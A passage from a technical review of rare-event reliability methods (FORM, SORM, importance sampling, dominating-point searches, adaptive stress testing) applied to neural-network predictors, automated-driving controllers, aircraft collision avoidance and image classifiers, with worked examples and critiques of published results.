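The theorem concerns growth rates and gives no error bound at any particular threshold. It also implies that the ratio of −log p to β²/2 approaches 1, so p is roughly exp(−β²/2). For the braking car, this estimate is 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, twelve times the true probability, while FORM is exact.

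The assumptions are stricter than they look. Mixtures of normal distributions cause little trouble because the search can treat each component separately. For other distributions, the usual percentile mapping makes the inputs normal but bends the flat pieces of the network, so the linear constraints no longer describe it. Networks with smooth units such as tanh have no flat pieces, so the constraints don't describe them either. Read literally, the theorem also excludes random forests, although the search still works on them. A forest's output can never exceed the highest value stored in its trees, so the failure probability is zero for any threshold above that value.

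### Tests on fitted predictors

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested the method on three problems in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, a revised version of the 2020 paper. In the first, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units on 2,601 values of a known function of two inputs. The search found a single dominating point at (3.37, 2.61). Drawing 50,000 samples around it gave probabilities similar to those from uniform sampling over a square. As they made failures rarer by shrinking the spread of the inputs, the relative error per sample rose from about 2.5 to 10 for their method and from 5 to 55 for uniform sampling. With 50,000 samples, the values for the rarest failures correspond to errors of roughly 4% and 25%.

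Uniform sampling does not use the dominating point, so the agreement is good evidence that the search and the sampling worked. But both methods sampled the fitted network, and the search finds the exact design point of whatever model it is given, so errors in the network carry over into the result. Because the function behind the training data is known, its own design point can be calculated too. With inputs of standard deviation 1, the design point is 4.15 from the origin for the function, 4.26 for the network and 4.04 for a random forest trained on the same data. These differences matter more for rarer failures. At an input variance of 0.3, which Bai and colleagues also used, the distances for the function and the network become 7.58 and 7.77, and Φ(−β) for the network is less than a quarter of the value for the function.

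The second problem had two separate failure regions, and the search found a dominating point for each. For the network, these points were (0.11, 4.16) and (4.19, 3.59). The sampling results again agreed with those from uniform sampling.

The third experiment used real data, ten measurements from each of 19,020 telescope images of particle showers. Bai and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 units to tell gamma rays from background, took one correctly classified image, and estimated how often random noise in its measurements would change the classification. The search found 217 dominating points for the network and 53 for a random forest. They judged the estimates very accurate because the confidence intervals were narrow, but the theorem on missed points shows that narrow intervals are weak evidence by themselves. The estimates are better supported by the fact that the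 search ran until no failing input was left.

The proven upper limit on the variance grows in proportion to the number of centres, so 217 centres could in the worst case need 217 times as many runs as one centre.

### From a driving simulator to a classifier

A driving simulator offers no list of linear pieces to search. Deep-PrAE, the method that Arief and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces its failure region with that of a trained classifier:

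1. Run the simulator on a first batch of inputs that contains plenty of failures, and label each run safe or failed. Any rare-event method can supply the batch.
2. Train a ReLU network to predict the label.
3. Adjust the network's decision threshold until every input that it classes as safe is provably safe.
4. Find all the dominating points of the network's failure region with the cutting search.
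5. Sample around them, and let the network decide which draws fail.

Step 3 relies on monotonicity, as the 2017 study of background traffic did. In the version that Arief and colleagues call orthogonal monotonicity, if one input fails, so does any input that is at least as dangerous in every coordinate. Therefore, if a run is safe, any input that is no more dangerous in every coordinate is also safe.

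Suppose the braking car stops just short of the obstacle in four runs, with gaps of 37, 39, 41 and 45 m and reaction times of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0 s. Any encounter with a gap at least as long and a reaction at least as fast as in one of these runs must be safe. The remaining encounters have a total probability of 7.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is an upper limit on the crash probability and about four times the true value of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. Similarly, if the car just touched the obstacle in four runs with almost the same inputs, any encounter with a shorter gap and a slower reaction than in one of those runs would also be a crash, so the crash probability would be at least 6.7 × 10⁻⁷.

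An analyst could sample this staircase-shaped region directly, but every step can add a dominating point. The neural network's boundary around the region is smoother and so needs fewer of these points. In step 3, the network's safe region has to fit inside the region that the safe runs prove safe. The network's failure region then contains every real failure, so its failure probability cannot be lower than the simulator's. A second mixed-integer programme checks the fit.

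The resulting guarantee limits only underestimation. With a number of samples that grows polynomially in log(1/p), the chance that the estimate falls below the true probability by more than a chosen fraction stays under a chosen small level. This holds even with a poor classifier, which only loosens the upper bound.

The looseness of the bound depends strongly on the number of inputs. In the bounds that Arief and colleagues derived, the key term shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d) for n first-batch runs and d inputs. Halving this term takes about four times as many runs with two inputs and about 33,000 times as many with 15.

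### Tests with and without a known answer

Arief and colleagues first tested Deep-PrAE on a problem with two inputs, two dominating points and failure probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁴. They calculated these probabilities separately by sampling with full knowledge of the failure region. They compared Deep-PrAE with adaptive multilevel splitting and with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a sampling distribution to the most dangerous runs so far. Each method used 30,000 samples.

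The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of the two points. It underestimated the probability by about 50%, though its own calculated error mostly stayed below 5%. Splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method with two normal distributions did well. Deep-PrAE's upper and lower bounds always contained the true value, even though its first batch came from the cross-entropy version that had missed a point. The upper bound from the raw staircase was up to two orders of magnitude looser.

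The driving test has no known answer. A car follows a human-driven vehicle for 60 s, and the leading vehicle's throttle changes randomly every 4 s, which gives 15 normally distributed inputs. The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula based on speed, gap and closing speed, controls the following car. A crash occurs if the gap becomes negative. The parameter γ sets how hard the car can brake, from 2 m/s² at γ = 1 to 4 m/s² at γ = 2. Even the higher limit is half that of the car in the earlier example.

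| Method | Outcome with 10,000 samples |
|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | No crashes |
| Cross-entropy, one normal distribution | Stable estimate, probably too low |
| Adaptive multilevel splitting | Stable estimate, probably too low |
| Cross-entropy, 64 normal distributions | Higher estimate |
| Deep-PrAE's sampling centres, with the simulator judging each draw | Higher estimate |
| Deep-PrAE | Upper and lower bounds consistent with each other |

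Two other methods gave higher estimates, so Arief and colleagues concluded that the estimates from splitting and the first cross-entropy version were too low. This reasoning is plausible because the two other methods can also miss failures, which usually lowers an estimate. But crude Monte Carlo produced no crashes, so the test cannot show how close any estimate was to the true value.

At γ = 1, the classifier's failure region had 42 dominating points, compared with 5,644 for the raw staircase, and the search took a quarter of the time. Arief and colleagues estimated that checking whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸ takes about 1,000 simulator runs and 400 s, compared with 3.7 months for crude Monte Carlo. The small sampling error they reported for this case measures the uncertainty in the bound, but doesn't include the gap between the bound and the true crash rate.

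### Later versions

The certifiable version of 2021 kept the two stages but extended the search from normal inputs to many light-tailed distributions, whose extreme values become exponentially unlikely. Arief and colleagues replaced half the squared distance with the rate function as the quantity to minimise. In the theory of large deviations, the rate function measures how unlikely a point is, and it reduces to half the squared distance for normal inputs. They also added harder tests, including a system with five inputs that fails everywhere outside a ball. Its failure region has infinitely many dominating points, so no finite set of centres can include them all.

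*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, from 2022, introduced a version of the method that estimates the failure probability itself instead of an upper bound, and so loses the guarantee against underestimation. This main version, Deep IS, does not adjust the classifier's threshold. It uses the network only to find the sampling centres, then runs the draws on the real system to determine which fail. Rasch and colleagues had used the same arrangement in 2019. Another version, iterative Robust Deep IS, keeps the upper bound but collects the first batch in several rounds, each centred on the dominating points from the round before.

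In that paper's driving test, one vehicle cuts in ahead of the automated car while another follows closely behind. A simple distance-keeping controller drives the car for 15 steps of 0.6 s each.

| Method | Crash probability | Runs reported for a 20% error |
|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | about 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 431,210 |
| Deep IS | about 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 178,832 |
| Deep-PrAE upper bound | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 32,044 |
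| Iterative upper bound | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 40,231 |

Deep IS came within 1% of a reference estimate from a million crude Monte Carlo runs. That reference is based on about 20 crashes and has a standard error of about 22%, so such a close match is partly luck. The match still rules out an error as large as missing a major failure region would cause. The original upper bound was about five times the reference. The paper gives the iterative bound as 2.49 times the reference, but its estimates imply a ratio above 3.

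The number of runs fell by a factor of only 2.4, and even this figure is uncertain. At a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵, crude Monte Carlo should need about 1.25 million runs for a 20% error, nearly three times the number reported. The paper describes a gain of around two as unappealing, given the computing needed to train the network and find the points. The two upper bounds reached a 20% error sooner partly because 20% of a larger estimate is a larger absolute error.

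### When monotonicity fails or the search stops early

Suppose a software fault makes the braking car crash whenever the gap is between 44 and 45 m and the reaction time is between 0.7 and 0.8 s. These encounters have a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, which raises the true crash probability to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. The run with a gap of 41 m and a reaction time of 0.8 s still ends safely, so the monotonicity assumption wrongly implies that the faulty encounters are safe. The upper bound therefore stays at 7.2 × 10⁻⁶, less than half the true value.

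A crash with a longer gap and a faster reaction than in some safe run would expose the fault. Checking the first batch for such contradictions requires no extra runs, but the batch can easily miss a small pocket of failures.

For the car-following test, Arief and colleagues checked monotonicity by plotting crashes for pairs of inputs chosen from five of the 15, with the remaining inputs fixed. All the plots looked monotone, but they cover only 10 of the 105 possible pairs, and the paper describes the task only as close to monotone. The task could fail to be monotone because, if the leading vehicle brakes early, both vehicles may be travelling more slowly when it brakes again, which can make the second braking less dangerous. For tasks that are clearly not monotone, Arief and colleagues offer no guarantee and suggest learning a transformation of the inputs that would make the task monotone.

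The second weak point is the search, which is NP-hard. No polynomial-time algorithm for it is known, although specialised solvers often do well. In the first test by Bai and colleagues, finding the first dominating point took 0.2 to 0.44 s for networks of 150 to 200 units, with no clear upward trend. This is encouraging, but the test covered a narrow range of sizes and only two inputs, and the times are for the first point only.

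The search was much slower for the traffic-sign classifier in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*. The network that approximated its failure region had only 72 units in its four layers, but its inputs were the pixels of a 32 × 32 image. Finding the first 100 dominating points took 72 hours, or about 43 minutes each, and the search stopped with many more still to find. Different hardware may explain some of the gap, but a smaller network took thousands of times longer per point. The number of inputs and the growing list of cuts can evidently matter more than the number of units.

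Stopping early removes the efficiency guarantee, but the search finds the nearest failures first, so every failure not yet covered lies at least as far from the origin as the last point found. If that distance is 5, these failures have a total probability of at most 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ with two inputs and 0.5% with ten. With an image as input, this limit is useless because almost all random inputs lie farther than 5 from the origin.

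### Learned controllers

In these driving tests, simple rules drive the cars, and the neural networks approximate the simulator's failure region. Deep-PrAE and Deep IS need only safe or failed labels, so they could test a learned controller in the same way. The monotonicity assumption would be harder to justify, since a trained network may handle a severe situation well and a milder one badly.

The exact search is even harder to apply to a controller. Bai and colleagues describe a system in which a network's prediction feeds into further decisions, but their method, which they present as a first step, covers only the network. A controller also acts repeatedly, so with 200 ReLU units and 200 time steps, the constraints would contain 40,000 binary variables, 200 times as many as in their largest timed example. The vehicle dynamics and the failure measure would also have to be piecewise linear.

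## Controllers disturbed at every time step

Most of the inputs so far, such as the gap to an obstacle or a reaction time, were fixed before the run began. Sensor noise and gusts of wind change during a run, and the controller responds to each change. A run with one disturbance at each of 100 time steps has 100 inputs, and a run with six noisy measurements at each of 200 steps has 1,200.

The same definitions apply when a controller is disturbed at every time step. A sequence of disturbances is one point in standard normal space, and its squared distance from the origin is the sum of the squared disturbances. The design point is the failing sequence with the smallest sum, and the run it produces is the most likely failing trajectory.

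### A random walk with 100 inputs

Suppose a position starts at 0 and moves at each step by an independent standard normal disturbance, with no controller to correct it. The system fails if the position is above 40 after 100 steps:

G(u) = 40 − (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₁₀₀)

The boundary is flat. The sum of the squared disturbances is smallest on it when all the disturbances are equal, so the design point is a disturbance of 0.4 at every step. Its distance from the origin is √(100 × 0.4²) = 4, and FORM gives a failure probability of Φ(−4) = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. This is exact because the final position is normal with a standard deviation of 10.

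Der Kiureghian's *Time-Variant Reliability Analysis by FORM and SORM* (2024) gives the same result for any linear system with normal disturbances. The response at a chosen time is a weighted sum of the disturbances, and β is the threshold divided by the length of the vector of weights. If a controller removes 5% of the deviation at each step, the last disturbance has weight 1 and each earlier one has 0.95 times the weight of the next. A β of 4 then corresponds to a threshold of 12.8 instead of 40. At the design point, the disturbances grow to 1.25 at the last step, and the importance factors of the last 14 steps add up to 76%.

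A system usually has to stay safe throughout the run, not only at the end. If the uncontrolled walk counts as failing when it exceeds 40 at any step, the design point and β stay the same, but the probability rises to about 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, or 1.6 times the FORM value. The flat surface at the design point covers only the walks that end above 40, not those that cross it and come back. In continuous time, a path that touches 40 is equally likely to end above or below it, so the true probability would be exactly twice the FORM value. The ratio is lower for a walk that moves in steps because it overshoots 40 when it crosses, which makes it more likely to end above.

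The failure region now has 100 dominating points, one for each step at which the walk can cross. Only the last is a local design point, so repeated gradient searches would not find the others. Adding the probabilities of all 100 half-spaces gives an upper bound of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, more than six times the true probability, because a failing walk spends about six steps above 40 on average and the sum counts each of those steps. Der Kiureghian instead treats the time points as a series system, which fails if any component fails, and includes the correlations between them. For this walk that calculation would be exact, but it needs a 100-dimensional normal probability. Surface decomposition and related methods use the same linear structure. *Surface decomposition method for sensitivity analysis of first-passage dynamic reliability* (2025) lists several sampling techniques that are extremely efficient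 for linear systems under normal noise.

### Flat and curved boundaries in many dimensions

A draw of 100 standard normal variables typically lies about 10 from the origin, and one that makes the walk fail about 10.8, while the design point lies at 4. At the design point, the walk climbs smoothly by 0.4 per step. Failing runs in practice have a similar upward trend with ordinary noise on top, so none of them looks like the design point.

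This does no harm when the boundary is flat, because only the component in the direction of the design point determines whether a run fails. For the walk that must end above 40, sampling around the design point needs about 450 runs for a 10% error, compared with 3.2 million for crude Monte Carlo. It would also need about 450 runs for a walk of 10,000 steps if β were still 4.

In soil mechanics, *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) used 200 standard normal inputs to describe how the strength of a slope varies from place to place. By sampling from a shifted density, it estimated a failure probability of 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ from 300 solutions of the slope model, with an interval from 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 12.0 × 10⁻⁴. On average, 300 crude Monte Carlo runs would produce 0.27 failures.

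FORM can greatly overestimate the failure probability when the boundary curves in many directions. With β = 4 and a curvature of 0.25 in one direction, Breitung's formula multiplies the FORM estimate by 1/√2. Ten such directions multiply it by 1/32, from 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.9 × 10⁻⁷. Numerical integration over a parabolic boundary gives 7.1 × 10⁻⁷, so FORM is 45 times too high and SORM is still 40% too high. Much weaker curvature can cause as large an error if it affects every input. With a curvature of only 0.02 in each of the other 99 directions of a 100-input problem, FORM is about 80 times too high.

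The curvature can come from the input distributions alone. *An efficient surrogate-aided importance sampling framework for reliability analysis* (2020) tests a system that fails when a sum of lognormal variables exceeds a limit. The boundary is flat in the original units but curved in standard normal space, and FORM fails when there are many variables. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) reports an argument by Katafygiotis and Zuev that choosing a suitable importance sampling density is practically impossible for strongly nonlinear problems, because the neighbourhood of the design point may contribute little to the failure probability.

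Schorlepp and Grafke (2025), in *Scalability of the second-order reliability method for stochastic differential equations*, argue that high dimension alone is not a problem for SORM, because most factors in its correction are close to 1 if the curvatures shrink fast enough. A few hundred directions are then enough, however finely the simulation divides time. *Scalable Methods for Computing Sharp Extreme Event Probabilities in Infinite-Dimensional Stochastic Systems* (2023) had used this property for noise of constant strength. When the strength depends on the state, the curvatures shrink too slowly, and the number of directions needed grows with the number of time steps. Schorlepp and Grafke derived a corrected formula that again needs only the few hundred directions with the largest curvatures. Their program computes the effect of the second-derivative matrix on one direction at a time,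 without storing the full matrix. Each direction takes about as much computation as two simulation runs.

They tested the approach on a predator-prey model with two noise inputs per time step. At 4,000 steps (8,000 inputs), SORM gave a probability of 1.85 × 10⁻⁴ for an unusually large prey population. Crude Monte Carlo with 520,000 runs gave a 95% interval from 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.32 × 10⁻⁴. The distance they report implies a FORM estimate of about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is also within this interval, so this comparison is not evidence that the curvature correction helped. SORM also closely matched Monte Carlo results in a larger comparison, with 900 million runs at each of three noise levels. The search for the design point took between 41 and 47 iterations whether there were 250 time steps or 4,000.

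These results are for smooth equations with a single design point and no controller. A neural controller could meet the smoothness condition if its units are smooth, such as tanh, but not if they are ReLU. Schorlepp and Grafke recommend SORM as a first step for complicated failure regions, not as a replacement for sampling.

### Adaptive stress testing

Finding the likeliest failing trajectory is a goal in its own right in aviation and driving research. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search as a game against the system under test. At each time step a reinforcement learning agent chooses the disturbance, and over many runs it learns which choices earn the most reward:

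- At every step before the end, it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability density.
- At the end of a failing run, it receives a fixed bonus.
- At the end of a safe run, it pays a penalty equal to the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failure.

If the bonus is large enough, the agent first learns to cause failures and then learns to cause them with more likely disturbances. For standard normal disturbances, the log density is a constant minus half the square of the disturbance, so the best failing run among runs of equal length is the design point.

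The method needs no gradients, and it can work without access to the simulator's internal state. Without that access, the agent chooses only the seed of the random number generator at each step, and the simulator returns the likelihood, the miss distance and whether a failure occurred. A tree search returns to promising situations by replaying the seeds that led to them. Lee and colleagues used the method to find likely near mid-air collisions with prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system they received as compiled software. They also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor did not.

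*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to an automated car and replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found failures that were more probable, with less effort. The tree search had therefore missed the most probable failure. In FORM, missing that failure would make β too large and the estimated failure probability too low.

The reward favors early failures because it adds up log densities only until the failure, and each step with a standard normal disturbance lowers the total by at least 0.92, even if the disturbance is zero. In the random walk that can fail at any step, the path with the highest total reaches 40 in about 30 steps, with disturbances of 1.3 each. These disturbances form a point 7.3 from the origin, and the chance of crossing 40 so early is below 10⁻¹². Filling the unused steps with zero disturbances removes this bias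 and restores the design point at 0.4 per step.

Even the correct trajectory does not give a failure probability. The density of the walk's design point is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, but this is a density in 100 dimensions, and any single exact trajectory has probability zero. The failure probability depends on how much of the surrounding space also fails. For example, the flat boundary and the one with ten curved directions have the same most likely failure at β = 4, but their failure probabilities are 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and 7.1 × 10⁻⁷. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) therefore treats the task as optimisation and does not estimate how often failures occur.

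### Why a disturbance should react to the state

Importance sampling can be centred on the trajectory, as in the Daimler and Dynardo study. For a sequence of disturbances, this means shifting the disturbance at each step by an amount that is the same in every run, whatever has happened earlier in that run.

When the random walk fails by crossing 40 at any step, sampling with a fixed shift of 0.4 takes about 1,400 runs to reach a 10% error. Some walks cross 40 and then fall back, and these rare runs have large weights. If the sampler stops applying the shift once the walk has crossed, so that the disturbance depends on the state, fewer than 570 runs are enough.

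A sampler can also react before the failure. For the earlier walk that must end above 40, the table shows three possible pushes for the next step when 50 steps remain.

| Position after 50 steps | Fixed shift | Steady push that would just reach 40 | Ideal average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 35 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The fixed shift is too small when the walk is behind and too large when it is ahead. The third column shows the design point recalculated from the current position, and it is close to the ideal.

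The ideal has an exact formula. Let P(s) be the probability of failure from state s, and let s′ be the state that follows disturbance x. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) gives the best sampling density as

q(x | s) = p(x | s) × P(s′) / P(s)

where p(x | s) is the real density of the disturbance. Each step then contributes a factor P(s)/P(s′) to the weight of the run. Multiplied over the whole run, the intermediate terms cancel and leave P(start)/P(end). Every run ends in failure, where P is 1, so every run has exactly the weight P(start), which is the failure probability. A single run would give the answer without error.

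The formula requires P for every state, including the starting state, whose P is the unknown quantity. An approximation of P is still useful because the weights correct for its errors.

A sampler that reacts to the state also helps when there are several kinds of failure. Suppose the walk fails if it ends above 40 or below −40. A fixed upward shift finds only half of the failures. The ideal sampler pushes neither way when the walk is at 0. If the walk has reached 5 after ten steps, the sampler pushes up by about 0.41, and at −5 it pushes down by the same amount. A mixture of two fixed shifts would also work here, but a long run with many ways to fail can require a very large number of shifts.

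### The same idea as optimal control

Control theorists derive the same sampler in continuous time. They add an artificial force that steers the simulated system towards failure, while the controller under test acts to keep it safe. *A Short Report on Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulation in Diffusions* (Gao, 2025) replaces the failure indicator with the exponential of a continuous penalty and shows that the best force follows the slope, with respect to the state, of the logarithm of that exponential's expected value. For the random walk, the slope of log P gives exactly the last column of the table.

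The function behind this force satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the standard equation of optimal control. As the noise weakens, the random part of the equation disappears, and the force follows the most likely path to failure from the current state. Gao shows that the number of runs needed for a given accuracy then no longer grows exponentially. The equation is hard to solve when there are many state variables, so he fits an approximate force to simulated runs.

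*Importance sampling in path space for diffusion processes with slow-fast variables* (Hartmann, Schütte and colleagues, 2015) simplifies the problem for systems with both slow and fast motion by taking the force from the limiting equations for the slow part, and bounds the resulting relative error. In structural engineering, *Estimation of time-variant system reliability of nonlinear randomly excited systems* (Kanjilal and Manohar, 2019) lets the force depend on the state of a vibrating structure and reports a significant reduction in variance for low failure probabilities. According to *Variational approach to rare event simulation using least-squares regression* (2019), interest in state-dependent schemes began with the observation that a constant shift can do worse than crude Monte Carlo.

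Path-integral control uses the same mathematics to design a controller. Patil (2025), in *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control*, describes how to calculate the best control input from many simulated noisy runs. *Higher-Order Approximation of Exit Functionals in Sampling-Based Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2026) also calculates the optimal controller's failure probability from uncontrolled runs, weighting each by exp(−cost/λ), where λ is a fixed constant. It proves that the error from dividing time into steps shrinks as a power of the step length. The weighting is valid only for the optimal controller of the stated problem, so it cannot give the failure probability of an arbitrary trained network.

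### The 2024 study of state-dependent proposals

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, taught neural networks to approximate the ideal sampler. The networks take the current state and return the mean and covariance of a normal distribution for the next disturbance. Training begins from the real disturbance distribution and repeats three steps:

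1. Simulate a batch of runs with disturbances from the current networks.
2. Compare each new run with one kept from earlier rounds, and accept or reject it so that the kept runs come to resemble likely failures. A smooth curve replaces the sharp line between safe and failed, so that near misses also count.
3. Adjust the networks to make the disturbances in the kept runs more probable.

The final estimate uses the weighted runs from all rounds, so the training runs are not wasted.

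The four test systems were an inverted pendulum under random torques, a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and an F-16 system that prevents crashes into the ground. The three baselines were crude Monte Carlo, a cross-entropy method whose disturbances do not depend on the state, and PG-AIS, which learns a sampling policy by reinforcement learning. Each method had 50,000 runs per trial. The table gives the average absolute error over ten trials, relative to a reference from 10 million crude Monte Carlo runs.

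| System | Inputs per run | Failure probability | Crude Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | PG-AIS | State-dependent networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Crosswalk | 500 | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 | 1,200 | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The new method had the lowest error on every system, though only by a modest margin on aircraft collision avoidance. Its 6% error on the pendulum is within the 7% standard error of the reference estimate, which is based on about 196 failures, so the test could not have detected a closer match.

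The pendulum can fall left or right, but the cross-entropy method sampled only one direction. Its estimates were 54% too low on average and varied by only 5 percentage points between trials, so repeating the analysis would not have revealed the error. The state-dependent networks added torque in whichever direction the pendulum was leaning.

The F-16 first levels its wings and then pulls up. The networks increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the pull-up, which delayed it. Delecki and colleagues suggest that the cross-entropy method had to spread its disturbances widely to reach the same failures. With so many inputs, even a spread that is slightly too wide makes the importance weights vary greatly. If the standard deviation of each of 1,200 disturbances is 10% too large, the variance of the weights is about 90 million, even though each disturbance on its own looks almost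 normal.

One safeguard, called a defensive mixture, is to draw some of the runs from the real distribution. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses one to choose starting states. If a tenth of all runs use real disturbances throughout, and the weights are computed from the whole mixture, no weight can exceed 10. Mixing separately at each step would only limit the weight to 10 per step, and these limits multiply over the run.

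The networks in this study generate the disturbances. The pendulum and the car follow conventional rules, and the collision avoidance task assumes perfect perception, so the results do not show how well the method would work with a learned controller. The study also never calculates β, so it does not test the accuracy of FORM on these systems.

### When the randomness comes from the network

A neural agent can also fail without outside disturbances, because many agents sample their actions from probabilities that the network computes. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate how often a series of these choices produces a rare event. They build the sampling distribution by changing the network's weights. The modified network's action probabilities depend on everything that has happened so far, as a state-dependent proposal's should,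 and the method needs no separate model of the state. The training objective rewards making the event more common but limits the change when the estimate becomes unstable.

The tests covered models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters and more than 300 rare events, with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹. Each event had an independent estimate of its probability. This is a much larger test on neural agents than the 2024 study, but it again tests importance sampling. A design-point search would work poorly on an agent that chooses between discrete actions, for the same reason as on the wet road.

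## Accuracy and cost against Monte Carlo and other methods

Most of the studies so far tested sampling, with or without using failure points to guide it, so they didn't establish how accurate FORM and SORM are on a neural network. Karim Tit and Teddy Furon compared FORM and SORM with sampling methods on image classifiers in 2024. Researchers have also tested several other rare-event methods against crude Monte Carlo on driving tasks.

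### What a fair comparison needs

A Monte Carlo reference based on 100 observed failures has a relative error of 10%, which is too large to distinguish a method that is 5% off from an exact one. Reducing the error to 1% takes 10,000 failures, or 10 billion runs if the failure probability is one in a million. Researchers therefore tend to test on systems that fail more often than the ones they care about. Gyllenhammar and colleagues found that a reference for their cruise control would need several billion runs, so they limited its sensing range to 30 m to make it crash more often.

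A reference result is necessary because a method's own error bar can be wrong. Arief and colleagues showed that importance sampling can miss a failure region without any sign of it in the sample. The method and the reference must also use the same simulator. In the Daimler and Dynardo study, the method agreed with crude Monte Carlo only on a surrogate model, and failures were much more frequent in the simulator itself.

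A comparison of computing time has to count every run used for searching, training a surrogate and tuning. It also has to allow for the longer runs needed to compute derivatives. At a failure probability of 1%, crude Monte Carlo needs 9,900 runs for a 10% error, so a method that first uses 10,000 runs for training already needs more. At one in a million, the same 10,000 runs hardly matter. Tuning runs are easy to overlook. Henning-Günther and colleagues tried several settings for two of their three search algorithms on a test function, but did not count these trials in the 10,000 runs they allow for each estimate.

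Repeating the whole procedure shows how much the estimates scatter, but a reference is needed to check whether they scatter around the right value. The direction of the error also matters. An underestimate can be at most 100% off, while an estimate of three times the right value is 200% off. A method that always returned zero would therefore have a lower average relative error than one that always returned three times the right value, although zero is the more dangerous answer.

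### FORM, SORM and adversarial attacks on image classifiers

Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, estimated the reliability of neural networks that classify images. They used the standard datasets MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 inputs) and CIFAR10 (colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 inputs). They compared their method with FORM, SORM and cross-entropy importance sampling.

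The systems are classifiers rather than controllers, so one run is a single pass through the network, with no vehicle, no time steps and no simulator to differentiate. Backpropagation therefore gives the gradient with little extra computation. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, a 2023 paper on the same problem, had already criticised earlier rare-event studies of classifiers for ignoring these gradients.

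An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. If the noise is normal with the same standard deviation σ in every pixel, the image with the smallest such change is the design point, and the length of that change divided by σ is β. A good attack can therefore be used to search for the design point. Tit and Furon use attacks to find the vulnerable region and then apply importance sampling there.

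The geometry also explains why a network can be easy to attack and still withstand random noise. Noise on a CIFAR10 image is typically √3,072 σ long, or about 55σ. If the failure boundary is flat and lies 4σ away, an attack needs to change the image by only 4σ. Random noise is 14 times as long, but almost none of it points towards the boundary, so it causes an error only 3 times in 100,000.

Tit and Furon report accurate estimates for various models on both collections. They acknowledge that the method depends on effective attacks and cannot handle very high-dimensional data such as ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Networks often process these at 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 inputs. The abstract gives no errors or numbers of network calls for their method, FORM or SORM, but simple examples show where FORM and SORM can go wrong on images.

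Suppose each of an image's 784 pixels has uniform rather than normal noise, and the failure boundary is flat in pixel space, four standard deviations of the summed noise from the original image. The true probability of failure is about 3.1 × 10⁻⁵. Converting each pixel to a standard normal variable bends the boundary slightly in every direction and moves the design point closer to the origin, to β = 2.90. FORM therefore gives 1.9 × 10⁻³, about 60 times too high. Breitung's correction multiplies this by 783 factors, each about 0.5% below 1, and gives 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is 8% too low. Importance sampling around the same design point would need about 1,800 runs for a 10% error, compared with 3.2 million for crude Monte Carlo.

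SORM does well here because all the curvature comes from the noise distribution, which has a known formula. If a ReLU network's own boundary bends, exact second derivatives do not capture this curvature, as explained earlier. Computing all of them is also a large task, since there are 307,720 distinct second derivatives for an MNIST image and 4.7 million for a CIFAR10 image.

An attack that stops at the wrong point harms both FORM and the sampling. Suppose the boundary is flat, the true β is 4, and the attack returns a boundary point that is farther from the origin than the nearest one.

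| Distance of the point found | FORM estimate | Runs for a 10% error when sampling around it |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (the design point) | Correct | 450 |
| 4.2 (5% too far) | 2.4 times too low | 2,700 |
| 5.0 (25% too far) | 110 times too low | 4.5 million |

For the weakest attack, importance sampling is slower than crude Monte Carlo, which needs 3.2 million runs. More runs would eventually correct the importance sampling estimate, but not the FORM estimate.

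Classifiers can also fail in several ways. MNIST and CIFAR10 each have ten classes, so each input has nine wrong answers. If the boundaries with all nine wrong classes were equally far away in perpendicular directions, FORM at one of them would give about a ninth of the true failure probability, and sampling around one of them would usually do the same. A separate attack towards each wrong class would find the other points to sample around.

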